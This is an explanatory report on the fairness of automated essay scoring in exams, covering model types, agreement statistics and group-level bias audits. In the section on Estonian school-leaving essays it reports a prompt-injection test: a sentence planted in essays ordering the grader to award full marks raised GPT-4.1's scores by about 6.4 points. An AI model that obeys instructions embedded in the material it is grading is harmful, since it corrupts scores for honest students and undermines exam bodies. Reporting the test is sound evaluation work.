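# Automated Essay Scoring in High-Stakes Exams: Fairness Audits and Validation by Student Group

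## How essays are scored by machine, and which exams rely on it

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program, called a scoring model, to assign a score to each written response. Developers usually train the model to predict the score a human rater would give. Researchers have worked on automated scoring since the 1960s, and exam bodies now rely on it at scale in state exams across the United States, commercial tests of English and a writing test that counts towards New Zealand's school-leaving certificate.

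Machine scores can be fast and cheap but unfair. A model may agree well with human raters across a whole year group and still score one group within it too low, such as students who learned English as a second language. Group validation means checking, separately for each group of students, whether the scores are accurate and mean the same thing as they do for other groups. The possible causes of unfair scores depend a good deal on how the developers built the model.

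### From rated essays to a scoring model

In *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the Texas Education Agency describes the steps for its state exam. Students first answer new questions in a field test that does not affect their results. Educators then apply the rubric (the written criteria for each score point) to a sample of the answers and agree on "anchor" responses that clearly illustrate each score. Human raters study the anchors, practise on further answers and must pass a qualifying set before scoring. Developers then fit the program to the field-test answers and their human scores, question by question, by adjusting the numbers inside the program until its output is as close as possible to the human scores.

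The Texas agency trains the program on some of the human-scored answers and tests it on the rest, because a program can do very well on the answers it was trained on just by learning their peculiarities. On the test answers, the agency wants the program to agree with human raters as often as the raters agree with one another, and to give each score about as often as they do.

The program learns what counts as good writing only from the raters' scores. If the raters marked some students too harshly, the program will too, and the held-back test cannot reveal this because it compares the program's scores with the same kind of human ratings. The program also has few examples to learn from when a kind of writing was rare among field-test students. As a partial remedy, the Texas program flags answers whose vocabulary does not overlap with the training answers, as well as answers near the border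 between two scores, and human raters then score them.

### Features, fine-tuning and prompts

The oldest way to build a scoring model is to measure features of the text and combine the measurements. Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade did this in the 1960s with rough measurements such as length. Later programs, such as e-rater from the American testing organisation ETS, used richer ones, including grammar, coherence and variety of vocabulary (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025, *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*). The method is still used. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) computed 108 features of Estonian school essays: 53 grammatical ones such as verb forms, 23 based on corrections proposed by spelling and grammar checkers, 20 measures of vocabulary and 12 surface measures such as sentence length.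 A regression then predicted the raters' scores from these features. The frequency of missing punctuation marks was the most useful feature for predicting the punctuation score. Variety of vocabulary, word length and the share of rare words all helped predict the vocabulary score.

Many of these features vary with a writer's background, although none records it. Writers whose first language has no articles tend to drop "the" and "a" in English, and a grammar feature will count every omission. Because the list of features is finite, a developer can examine each one, work out which students it affects and remove it.

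Fine-tuning replaces the list with a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Developers then continue its training on scored essays. *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), by the consultancy ClearPoint, reports that the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) built its model this way from a network called DeBERTa-v3-large, and added a large language model to screen responses for safety concerns. Because the model processes the whole text, anything that went along with higher or lower human scores in the training essays can affect its output. That can include dialect, a phrase carried over from Spanish, or perhaps the mention of a particular festival or neighbourhood. Developers do not choose these cues, and it is hard to find out afterwards which of them affect the scores.

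The newest method prompts a general-purpose large language model to score an essay using the rubric. It needs no scored essays, though the prompt sometimes includes a few as examples. The model has access to all the same cues, but it interprets them based on its general training rather than the judgments of the exam's own raters, so its errors may differ from theirs. Plasencia-Calaña found that trained models were more accurate than a prompted GPT-4o-mini, which produced fuller explanations. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even at the time, and the ranking may not hold for its successors. Plasencia-Calaña also points out that large language models typically offer no calibrated measure of confidence. An exam that uses the machine's confidence to decide which answers a person should read, as Texas does, would need another signal.

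### Prompted models on Estonia's school-leaving essays

Karjus and colleagues tried prompted models on the same Estonian essays, 781 by ninth-graders and 764 by twelfth-graders, from the 2024 trial run of the country's electronic exams. Two human raters had scored each essay. The rubric has nine categories, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. Each model received every essay nine times, once with the criteria for each category. Scoring all the ninth-grade essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

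The human scores used as a benchmark are themselves not fully reliable. In the real upper secondary exam of 2024, 8.5 percent of 7,672 essays needed a third rater because the first two scores were more than 30 percent apart. Students appealed 96 results that year, and 60 percent of the appeals raised the score.

On the ninth-grade essays, the better models came fairly close to the human scores. GPT-4o and o4-mini missed the average of the two raters by about 2.7 points out of 27, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.7 points too low on average. Scoring was less accurate on the twelfth-grade essays. GPT-4.1 scored them 4.7 points too high, compared with a human average of 13.9, and a prompt that asked for strictness only reduced the excess to 4.3. Karjus and colleagues also calculated a human range for each essay, from the sum of the lower of the two raters' scores in each category to the sum of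 the higher ones. Between 36 and 68 percent of the machine totals fell inside this range, depending on the model and the grade, which does not fit their conclusion that the models always stayed within it.

The regression on measured features matched or beat the prompted models in the five language categories it covered, most clearly in punctuation, spelling and formatting. Its task was easier, though, because it could match a rater average of 1.5 exactly, while the language models had to choose a whole number. Unlike a count of commas, a prompted model can also be swayed by instructions written into an essay. When the researchers added a sentence to 100 essays ordering the grader to award full marks, GPT-4.1's scores rose by an average of 6.4 points under a prompt with no protection against such instructions.

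Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the sizes of the errors are already dated. The study also doesn't show whether any group of students got harsher marks than its essays deserved, because the researchers reported the machines' accuracy only for each grade as a whole, even though they had each student's sex on record.

### Measuring agreement

Audits of scoring models rely on a few statistics, which a small invented example can illustrate. In the example, a human and a machine each score ten essays from 1 to 4. Five of the essays are by English learners, students whom a school system classifies as still learning English.

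| Essay | Writer | Human score | Machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English learner | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | English learner | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | English learner | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | English learner | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | English learner | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Other student | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Other student | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Other student | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Other student | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | Other student | 4 | 4 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays on which the two scores match. They match on seven of the ten, so exact agreement is 70 percent.

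*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) measures agreement between human and machine scores, corrected for chance. It uses the squared difference between the two scores on each essay, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Three of the ten essays differ by one point and the rest match, so the average squared difference is 3/10, or 0.3. The chance level is the average squared difference across all 100 pairings of a human score with a machine score, which is 1.86. QWK is then 1 − 0.3/1.86, or about 0.84. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

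*Standardised mean difference* (SMD) shows whether the machine is harsher or more lenient overall. It is the machine mean minus the human mean, divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Here it is (2.6 − 2.7)/1.01, or about −0.10. The minus sign means the machine is slightly harsher. Some reports, including Texas's, subtract the machine mean from the human mean instead, which flips the sign.

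A *score gap* is the difference between two groups' mean scores from the same scorer. The human scorer's mean is 3.2 for the other students and 2.2 for the English learners, a gap of 1.0. The machine's means are 3.4 and 1.8, a gap of 1.6.

Agreement between machine and human scores depends on the scale used. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared New Zealand's model with human markers on the May 2026 test. On single rubric elements, scored 0 to 4, exact agreement was 79.6 percent and QWK was 0.763. On the total out of 16, exact agreement fell to 40.1 percent while QWK rose to 0.872. Exact matches are harder to achieve on a longer scale, but a one-point difference is smaller relative to the spread of scores. The model gave slightly lower scores than the markers, with an effect size of −0.11 on the single elements. These figures describe the harder cases,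 because the sample consisted of responses that NZQA had selected for human marking, many of them near the pass boundary or flagged for low confidence.

Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) put the usual QWK between two human markers at about 0.6 per rubric element in an earlier review, *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*. That figure comes from other writing tests, so it is a rough guide to what a machine should reach on this one.

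### Exams that use machine scores

American state exams are the largest group of exams that rely on machine scoring. Their scores count toward school and district ratings, and in some states students need a passing score to graduate. Texas uses hybrid scoring, in which the machine scores every response, human raters rescore a selected share, and the human score counts for those responses. Ohio finished moving all state tests to machine scoring in spring 2018, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). To check the machine's scores, human raters also score the first 500 responses of each testing window and 25 percent of responses throughout it, according to a process description updated in January (Ohio Department of Education, 2026).

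Massachusetts combines human and automated scoring for English essays, while people score the other written answers in English, mathematics, science and civics, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. Government Technology reported that errors in the automated scoring led to 1,400 incorrect scores in 2025. It also described New Jersey as moving away from having both a machine and a person score every piece of writing. Pearson's *automated scoring 5 things to know and a history lesson* lists thirteen states that use automated scoring, including California, Florida and Illinois. Pearson sells such scoring, and its list does not show how much of the scoring people still do in each state.

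Universities and immigration authorities use English tests to help decide who may study, and sometimes settle, in an English-speaking country. Pearson lists TOEFL, which universities use in admissions, among the tests with automated scoring. Karjus and colleagues, citing a 2025 case study, describe scoring as fully automated for Pearson's own PTE Academic, which both universities and immigration authorities accept.

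New Zealand went from piloting machine scoring to using it live within a year. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) tried it on over 36,000 writing assessments in 2024. In *Embracing AI in student assessments*, NZQA's chief executive, Klinkum (2025), wrote that over 55,000 students sat the literacy writing test in May 2025 and that machine marking helped return the results three and a half weeks sooner than the year before. NZQA's *AI Marking and Assessment* reports that human markers checked the responses near the pass boundary, which were more than a third of the total, and mentions plans to pilot AI marking in selected end-of-year exams. A commercial program did the live marking in 2025. NZQA's own model replaced it in May 2026, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

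RNZ's *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students* (2026) reports that about 15,000 students in the last two school years had not met the reading, writing and mathematics requirement by the end of 2025 and so could not receive any certificate. Only some of them fell short in writing, and that number is unknown.

Estonia and South Korea are at an earlier stage. Estonia's school-leaving exams, which affect access to further education, are due to move to computers in spring 2027, after official trials in February and March, according to Õpetajate Leht's *E-eksamid on vaid viie kuu kaugusel* (2026). Typed essays make machine scoring possible, but the study by Karjus and colleagues is research, and they want people to decide the final grade. South Korea plans to add essay-style questions to its college entrance exam, and a presidential commission is considering AI as a way to keep the grading fair,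 according to Jung's *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers* (2026).

### Who the students are and what the test measures

School systems label students as English learners when they arrive with limited English and remove the label when they show enough proficiency, so the group includes only students who have not yet reached that level. A student's first language does not change, so a seventeen-year-old who grew up speaking Vietnamese and lost the label at ten still has Vietnamese as a first language. School audits usually have English learner status on file. Admission tests draw people from many countries, whom no single school system has classified, so their audits use first language instead. New Zealand's reviewers compared students by gender, Māori and Pacific ethnicity, and an index of socio-economic disadvantage, rather than by English learner status or first language.

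Whether a lower score for imperfect English is an error depends on the test's purpose. On the Texas essay, two of the five points are for language conventions, and a student who keeps dropping articles can properly lose them. The Texas Education Agency also uses machine scoring for short answers in science and social studies, where the construct (the ability the test is meant to measure) is knowledge of the subject. If weak grammar lowers the score of a correct biology answer, the result is construct-irrelevant variance, a difference in scores caused by something the test is not meant to measure.

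The same problem can arise within a writing test that scores ideas and language separately. In New Zealand, human markers' scores for content and language had a correlation of 0.63. Dong and Darr found a correlation of 0.93 for the machine's scores, or 0.80 before rounding to whole points. A student with good ideas and limited English should get quite different scores on the two elements, but the machine separates the elements less than human markers do.

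## Why good overall agreement can hide unfair scoring of one group

A scoring model's overall error is an average, and errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Each group contributes its own mean error multiplied by its share of the students. Suppose that 85 percent of the students in an exam are fluent in English and the machine gives them 0.05 points too much on average. The other 15 percent are English learners, and the machine gives them 0.30 points too little. The overall mean error is then

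0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × (−0.30) = 0.0425 − 0.045 = −0.0025 points.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the overall standardized mean difference is −0.002, which rounds to zero. For the English learners alone it is −0.30/1.5, or −0.20, twice the limit of 0.10 that Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in 2012 and that test developers still commonly use. Because scores are whole points, a mean shortfall of 0.30 could mean that three English learners in ten lose a full point and the rest lose nothing.

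QWK barely changes either. The two errors add about 0.016 to the average squared difference between human and machine scores (0.85 × 0.05² + 0.15 × 0.30²). QWK divides this average by the value expected by chance, which is about 4.5 (2 × 1.5²) if both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The errors therefore lower QWK by 0.016/4.5, or less than 0.004. A model with a QWK of 0.850 would have reached about 0.853 without them, and no exam body would investigate a difference that small.

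Scoring errors can also cancel out within a group. If the machine over-scores weak English learners and under-scores strong ones, the standardized mean difference (SMD) for English learners may be close to zero.

### What training does to a small group

Ordinary training tends to produce the kind of near-perfect cancellation shown in the example. Developers usually fit a model by minimising its average error over all the training essays. As *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) points out, every essay counts equally in that average, so a group that wrote 15 percent of the essays has 15 percent of the weight.

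Suppose that English learners make more surface errors than other students whose essays the raters consider equally good, and that a model relying on surface errors therefore scores them 0.35 points too low relative to everyone else. If the model minimises squared error, it shifts all scores by the amount that brings the overall mean error to zero, which leaves the larger group 0.0525 points too high and the English learners 0.2975 points too low. These figures almost exactly match those in the example. Any least-squares regression with a constant term has a mean error of zero across its training essays, even if it scores some groups too high and others too low. An overall SMD near zero is therefore almost guaranteed on essays similar to the training essays, and provides very little evidence about fairness.

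The relative error of 0.35 points arises because the same feature can relate differently to the true rating in different groups, which *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) identifies as one source of bias. Among students who grew up with English, missing articles might go along with hurried, poorly organised writing, so a model would be right to predict a low score for organisation. For a student whose first language has no articles, the same omissions may have nothing to do with organisation. If most of the training essays come from the first group, the model will apply that group's pattern to both.

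In *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, Johnson and McCaffrey (2023) found such a case in a reading test question that asked American middle school students which of two positions was more persuasive. They trained a deliberately simple model that used only the pairs of adjacent letters in each answer. Compared with human scoring, the model favoured Asian students over American Indian and Alaska Native students by 0.22 points on a four-point scale. Four of the five letter pairs that contributed most to this advantage came from words in the question itself, which Asian students were more likely to repeat. Asian students also used more distinct letter pairs, 127 on average against 82, and because most pairs had a positive weight, this alone was worth about 0.07 points. Johnson and McCaffrey leave it to subject experts to decide whether repeating the question's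 words is part of the skill being tested.

The model's overall agreement with the human scores on that question was tolerable, with a QWK of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.74. Both figures met the minimums set by PARCC, a consortium of American states that shared exams, which were 0.40 for QWK and 0.70 for correlation. PARCC also required the model's correlation to be within 0.10 of the correlation between two human raters. The raters' correlation was 0.88, so the model failed that test. Comparing the model with human raters is stricter than setting a fixed minimum, but it still measures agreement across all students together.

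English learners who write very well are especially at risk of unfairly low scores. There are few of them, so the model learns what a top answer looks like mostly from other students' essays. *BRIDGE the Gap* describes systematic under-scoring as a result.

### Three definitions of fair scoring

Comparing results by group requires deciding what should be equal between groups. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) distinguishes three answers. Each starts from the error on a single response, which is the machine score S minus the human score H.

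- **Equal accuracy:** the squared error, (S − H)², is equally large on average in every group.
- **Equal mean difference:** the error S − H has the same average in every group, so the machine is not harsher on one group than on another overall.
- **Equal difference at equal ability:** the error S − H has the same average for members of different groups who have the same ability. The human score stands in for ability.

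Loukina and colleagues at ETS used data from a speaking test, but the statistics apply equally to essays. They chose 4,452 test-takers, 742 for each of six first languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Human raters had scored each response from 1 to 4. For each definition of fairness, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in scoring error that first language could explain, which would be zero for a perfectly fair model.

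The researchers first tried the definitions on artificial models whose workings they knew. One gave random scores. Two others added random noise to the human score, so the scores they gave a German speaker and a Japanese speaker with the same human score could differ only by chance. A fourth predicted the score from the test-taker's home country and the country where the test took place alone. They then tested a real speech-scoring model with 77 features and two variants of it. One variant used a separate model for each first language. The other kept only the 34 features that differed little between language groups at the same human score.

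| Scoring model | Equal accuracy | Equal mean difference | Equal difference at same human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.0% | 18.9% | no effect |
| Human score plus a little noise | no effect | 1.2% | no effect |
| Human score plus more noise | 0.3% | 5.8% | no effect |
| Country only | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| Real model, 77 features | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Separate model for each language | 0.3% | no effect | 13.5% |
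| Real model, 34 features | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Each percentage is the share of variation in scoring error that first language explains, and "no effect" means the result was not statistically significant.

The country-only model comes close to passing the test of equal mean difference. It gives all test-takers roughly the average score for their country, so each group's mean is about right, but a German speaker who writes excellently gets the same score as one who writes poorly. Only comparing groups at the same human score reveals this flaw. Random scoring passes that comparison but fails badly on mean differences, because it gives the strongest and weakest groups the same average.

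The real models show the same conflict in milder form. Training a separate model for each language removed the mean differences but more than doubled the differences at the same human score. Dropping 43 features halved the differences at the same human score but increased the mean differences and lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.71 to 0.67.

Loukina and colleagues suggest that the choice between definitions of fairness depends on how the scores are used. Equal accuracy may matter most when several countries use a system separately and nobody compares scores between them. For a high-stakes international exam, they consider a model unacceptable if it treats equally able people differently, however accurate it is in each group. That seems right for a state exam too, since students from every group face the same pass mark.

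Equal accuracy across groups matters even when a group's mean error is zero. If a model scores half the group one point too high and the other half one point too low, the errors cancel out, but every student gets the wrong score. Yet *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that studies of student groups in live exams have mostly compared means and neglected how dependable the scores are. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), exam developers typically run, or at least report, only the standardized mean difference (SMD) for each group.

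### Scores pulled toward the middle

A model made of human scores plus random noise can fail a test of fairness between languages, even though it has no information about which language each student speaks. Loukina and colleagues found that the noisier of two such models, which had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, would lower the German speakers' mean from 3.35 to 3.16.

The reason is that a model trained to minimise squared error hedges. When the evidence in a response is unclear, a prediction near the overall average is the safest, so high scores come out too low and low scores too high. Johnson and McCaffrey give a formula for the effect on a group. If the model is fair in the sense that it treats equally able people alike, and its scores have a correlation of ρ with true ability, the group's mean error is

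(ρ² − 1) × (group mean − overall mean).

In the German case, ρ² is 0.83², or about 0.69, and the overall mean is 2.76. German speakers averaged 0.59 points above that mean, so the formula predicts an error of −0.31 × 0.59, or about −0.18, close to the reported drop. Japanese speakers averaged 2.29, and the formula predicts that their scores will rise by about 0.14. When Loukina and colleagues selected a subset of responses in which speakers of all six languages had the same distribution of human scores, the SMDs for this model almost vanished.

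The German speakers would still receive lower scores, and an SMD correctly shows this, but it doesn't identify the cause. The remedy is a more accurate model, especially at the ends of the scale, so a developer would waste time searching German speakers' responses for some peculiarity that the model mishandles.

For English learners, who tend to score below average, compression usually works the other way and raises the group's mean, which can hide a real penalty. If a group's mean is one point below the overall mean and the model's ρ² is 0.7, compression adds 0.30 points to the group's mean. If the model also deducts 0.30 points for features that the test should ignore, the group's SMD is zero. Strong writers in that group fare worst, because compression lowers their scores on top of the deduction.

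Some developers rescale the machine's scores so that their mean and spread match those of the human scores. Johnson and McCaffrey calculate that this removes the effect on group means only if the machine's scores track true ability exactly as well as a single human rating does. Group means still shift toward the overall mean if the machine is less accurate than that, and away from it if the machine is more accurate.

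Compression also occurs with large language models. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test that ETS had placed in a low, medium or high band. Gemma moved 42.3 percent of the low essays up and 27.0 percent of the high ones down. Part of this is unavoidable, because an essay in the bottom band can only move up. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) notes the same limit for physics answers scored from 0 to 2, since a machine cannot over-score an answer that already has a 2. But each band would have stayed the same size if the errors in the two directions had balanced, whereas Gemma's medium band grew from 54.3 to 60.1 percent of the essays.

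Plasencia-Calaña found that both a trained model and GPT-4o-mini had trouble assigning the lowest and highest scores. Giving rare scores more weight in training only partly helped the trained model.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) reports high agreement on fully correct and fully incorrect short answers and the lowest agreement in between, perhaps because partly correct answers are the hardest to judge. On such questions, a group with many partly correct answers is at risk of inaccurate scoring, so an auditor needs to check accuracy at each score level before interpreting a group's SMD.

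### Error in the human scores

Comparing students who have the same human score avoids the problem of compression, because a model that treats equally able students alike will shift all their scores by the same amount. This comparison would show whether the model is fair if human scores measured ability exactly, but a student may get a lenient or a strict rater. Test theory therefore defines a response's *true score* as the average it would receive from all possible raters. The *reliability* of human scores, r, is the share of their variation that comes from differences in true scores, and the rest comes from rater error.

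Given a human score H, the best estimate of the true score is

r × H + (1 − r) × group mean,

where r is the reliability within the group. The estimate lies between the score on the page and the mean of the student's group, because an unusually high score is more likely than a typical one to include some luck.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the true means are 3.2 for other students and 2.2 for English learners. Among students with a human score of 3, the other students' true scores average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3.2, or 3.04, and the English learners' true scores average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2.2, or 2.84. A machine that gave every response its exact true score would therefore score English learners 0.2 points lower, on average, than other students with the same human score. An auditor who treated the human score as an exact measure of ability would wrongly conclude that the machine was biased.

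The size of this false gap is (1 − r) times the difference between the group means, where r is the reliability of the human scores, so it grows when raters agree less or groups are further apart. In the speaking test, the correlation between two raters, an estimate of r, was only 0.66, and the German and Japanese means were 1.06 points apart. Even a perfect scorer would show a gap of roughly 0.34 × 1.06, or 0.36 points, between German and Japanese speakers with the same human score. The model with 77 features showed a gap of 0.49 points in the same direction. On this rough calculation, rater error could account for much of the apparent bias against Japanese speakers.

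Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the human scores as the truth, so the artificial models could not have revealed the problem. Later work on essays has the same limitation. For example, *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses the same three measures and also takes the human score as a proxy for ability.

Compression makes the machine appear to over-score a low-scoring group, but rater error makes it appear to under-score that group when the auditor compares students with equal human scores. These opposite effects probably help explain a strange result for German speakers, the highest-scoring group. The real model under-scored them by 0.11 points overall relative to Spanish speakers, but over-scored them by 0.16 points relative to Spanish speakers with the same human score.

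The fairness check in Debelak and Ziegler (2026), *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, avoids the second distortion but not the first. It requires comparable accuracy and a mean error near zero in every group, but it doesn't compare students of equal ability. A model that compresses the range of scores but otherwise treats groups alike will fail this check whenever the groups' means are far enough apart.

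### Comparing students with the same true score

Nobody can observe a true score, but researchers can estimate how much error the human scores contain and correct for it. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey did this in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (2022). They combined the human and machine scores into one quantity that holds all the information the two scores provide about the true score, and used it in place of the human score when comparing groups. Johnson and McCaffrey added two more methods in their 2023 chapter.

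One of these is errors-in-variables regression, and the perfect scorer from the example shows why it is needed. The auditor wants to know how machine scores depend on true scores and group membership, but has only human scores. Rater error flattens the relationship, so one extra point of human score goes with only 0.8 extra points of machine score. But rater error averages out over a whole group, so the groups' mean human scores are still one point apart. An ordinary regression therefore predicts a machine gap of 0.8 points. The actual gap is 1.0, and the remaining 0.2 appears as bias.

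To correct this, the auditor needs some responses that two people have scored. In the simplest case, half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the error variance of a single rating. Subtracting that amount from the variance of the human scores restores the slope to 0.8/0.8, or 1, and removes the apparent bias. Any real bias remains, so if the machine scored English learners 0.3 points too low, the ordinary regression would estimate the bias at 0.5 points and the corrected one at 0.3.

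The other method, a structural equation model, treats the human and machine scores as two imperfect measures of the same hidden true score. The auditor fits the model twice, first letting the machine's slope, starting level and amount of random error differ between groups, then forcing all three to be equal. If the first version fits the data significantly better, the machine scores students with the same true score differently depending on their group. This method can also detect a machine whose scores are right on average but noisier for one group.

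Johnson and McCaffrey applied both methods to three questions from the reading test, each with more than 16,000 answers, of which about 5 percent had a second human score. They found unfairness in all three questions with the structural equation model and in two with the regression. With so many answers, even trivial differences become statistically significant, and for the first two questions the largest gaps between ethnic groups were only 0.05 and 0.06 points on a three-point scale. The gap of 0.22 points described earlier came from the third. Johnson and McCaffrey set no general limit for an acceptable gap because it depends on the stakes and on how much the question counts. Small groups complicate any limit because their estimates are less certain.

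Auditors can correct measures of accuracy in the same way. The *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE) is the share of variation in true scores that the machine's scores account for. It was 0.78, 0.68 and 0.62 for the three questions. Casabianca and colleagues at ETS note that there is no widely accepted minimum PRMSE for using a model.

All these methods assume that human raters treat the groups alike. They remove random rater error, but not a harshness toward English learners that the raters share and the machine has learned from them. The methods also test only whether the machine treats equally able students alike. A university also wants a score of 3 to indicate the same ability whatever the applicant's background. When groups differ in average ability and the machine is imperfect, it can meet the first standard and still fail the second, for the same reason that a human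 score of 3 implied different true scores in the two groups above.

A developer who finds real unfairness can add a penalty for it to the quantity that training minimises, so that a small group's errors count for more than its share of the essays. Johnson and McCaffrey did this for the third reading question. A strong penalty removed most of the unfairness and lowered the PRMSE from 0.62 to 0.60. But they warned that the penalty changes the weights of features whether or not they belong to the skill being tested, and that closing the gap between language groups might open one between boys and girls. For a question that the machine scored this poorly, they thought the best decision might be not to use machine scoring at all.

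## Comparisons with human raters on school essays

In most fairness audits of essay scoring, researchers take student essays that human raters have already scored and that come with records of each writer's background. They score the essays by machine and calculate how far the machine's scores differ from the raters' scores for each group. This requires no access to a live exam, and much of the published work uses a few public essay collections.

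### Essay collections with demographic records

For years, researchers used essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition, more than any other collection. It has 12,980 essays by students in grades 7 to 10. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) points out that the collection contains only texts and scores, so it can't be used to compare groups.

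Newer American collections include information about the students who wrote the essays. PERSUADE 2.0 has over 25,000 argumentative essays on 15 topics by students in grades 6 to 12, with human scores from 1 to 6. It lists gender, race, English learner status, economic disadvantage and disability for most of them. ASAP 2.0 has about 24,000 argumentative essays and the same five fields. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) describes a third collection, ELLIPSE, which has 6,483 essays from grades 8 to 12. All its writers are English learners, so it cannot be used on its own to test whether a machine scores learners differently from other students.

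The PERSUADE and ASAP 2.0 datasets overlap. For example, both contain essays on whether exploring Venus is worthwhile. Several audits that seem to confirm each other independently therefore use similar essays, and sometimes the same ones.

Labels also differ between papers. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* uses English learner status in PERSUADE to divide students into "native" and "non-native" speakers, so former learners count as native speakers.

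### Audits of trained models from 2021 to 2024

*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three types of model for scoring how well upper elementary students used evidence from a text: one based on measured features, a neural network, and a hybrid of the two. Each type showed a different pattern of bias across gender, race and socio-economic status, which suggests that an exam body needs a new audit whenever it changes its model. The essays came from a private collection on a single topic, so other researchers could not easily check the result.

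*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* was much broader, testing nine models on 20,626 PERSUADE essays across 12 topics. Five models learned from essays on the same topic as the ones they scored, which is how exam bodies usually do it, and the other four learned from essays on different topics. The same-topic models were more accurate on average. The best of them, a shortened version of the language model BERT, reached a mean QWK of 0.811, compared with 0.744 for the best model trained on other topics.

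Of the five background fields, economic status was associated with scoring errors most often, and gender less often. The paper's printed fairness tables cover economic status and count the topics on which it explained a statistically significant share of the errors. The researchers concluded that same-topic models were more biased than models trained on other topics. On two of the three fairness definitions, that conclusion depends on one model, SkipFlow, a 2018 neural network designed to measure an essay's coherence. SkipFlow failed the tests of equal accuracy and equal mean difference on 10 topics each, and its errors were about 0.31 points larger for economically disadvantaged students. Without SkipFlow, the same-topic models had a significant mean difference on an average of 0.5 topics each, compared with 2.25 for the models trained on other topics.

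The results differ when students with the same human score are compared, though the same-topic models still did worse without SkipFlow, failing on an average of 2.5 topics each, compared with 1.25 with it. The shortened BERT failed on three topics, where economic status explained between 1.5 and 2.6 percent of the variation in its errors, but it showed no significant mean difference on any topic. If the two groups are about equally large, 2.6 percent is a gap of roughly a third of the errors' standard deviation, or somewhat under 0.2 points on the six-point scale. Random error in the human scores would produce the same pattern, so these failures are weak evidence of bias.

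### XLNet and the error in human scores

The same difficulty affects the best-known result from PERSUADE. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a language model that can handle long texts, and tested it on 10,356 essays. Its overall QWK with the final human scores was 0.864, higher than the 0.745 between pairs of human raters, and its overall SMD was close to zero, at −0.01.

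Kwako and Ormerod, who work at the testing company Cambium Assessment, then weighted the essays so that the two groups in each comparison had the same mix of human scores. XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. The human raters had also given higher average scores to girls and to White students, so XLNet appeared to magnify existing differences. It scored both English learners and economically disadvantaged students 0.10 lower than their classmates. These larger gaps were not statistically significant, partly because Kwako and Ormerod set a strict threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

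Random rater error would produce much of this pattern even if XLNet were perfectly fair. A rough estimate of this false gap is (1 − r) times the difference between the group means, where r is the reliability of the human scores. The agreement between two raters suggests that r is about 0.75 for a single rating. If the final score is as reliable as the average of two ratings, r is about 0.85. The table applies both values to the group means in PERSUADE. Its third and fourth columns are roughly comparable because the standard deviation of the scores is close to one point.

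| Comparison | Gap in human means (points) | False gap from rater error (points) | XLNet's gap at equal human scores (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners and other students | −0.66 | −0.10 to −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Disadvantaged and other students | −0.67 | −0.10 to −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Students with and without disabilities | −0.61 | −0.09 to −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Black and White students | −0.30 | −0.04 to −0.08 | −0.07 |
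| Hispanic and White students | −0.34 | −0.05 to −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Asian and White students | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.03 to +0.06 | +0.06 |

Five of XLNet's seven gaps fall within the range that rater error would produce, and the gap for disability falls slightly below it. Only the result for Asian students is in the opposite direction. The calculation is rough because XLNet is not a perfect scorer and the group means come from the whole collection, but it casts doubt on the magnification as a sign of bias.

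A real penalty is more plausible in the results for single topics. On all eleven topics for which Kwako and Ormerod give a full set of comparisons, English learners received lower automated scores than other students with the same human score. The gaps ranged from 0.09 to 0.37 standard deviations and averaged 0.21, which is twice the overall figure and somewhat more than rater error readily explains. Kwako and Ormerod do not explain why the topic results differ so much from the overall result. A second human score for some of the essays would help settle the matter, but PERSUADE includes only the final score.

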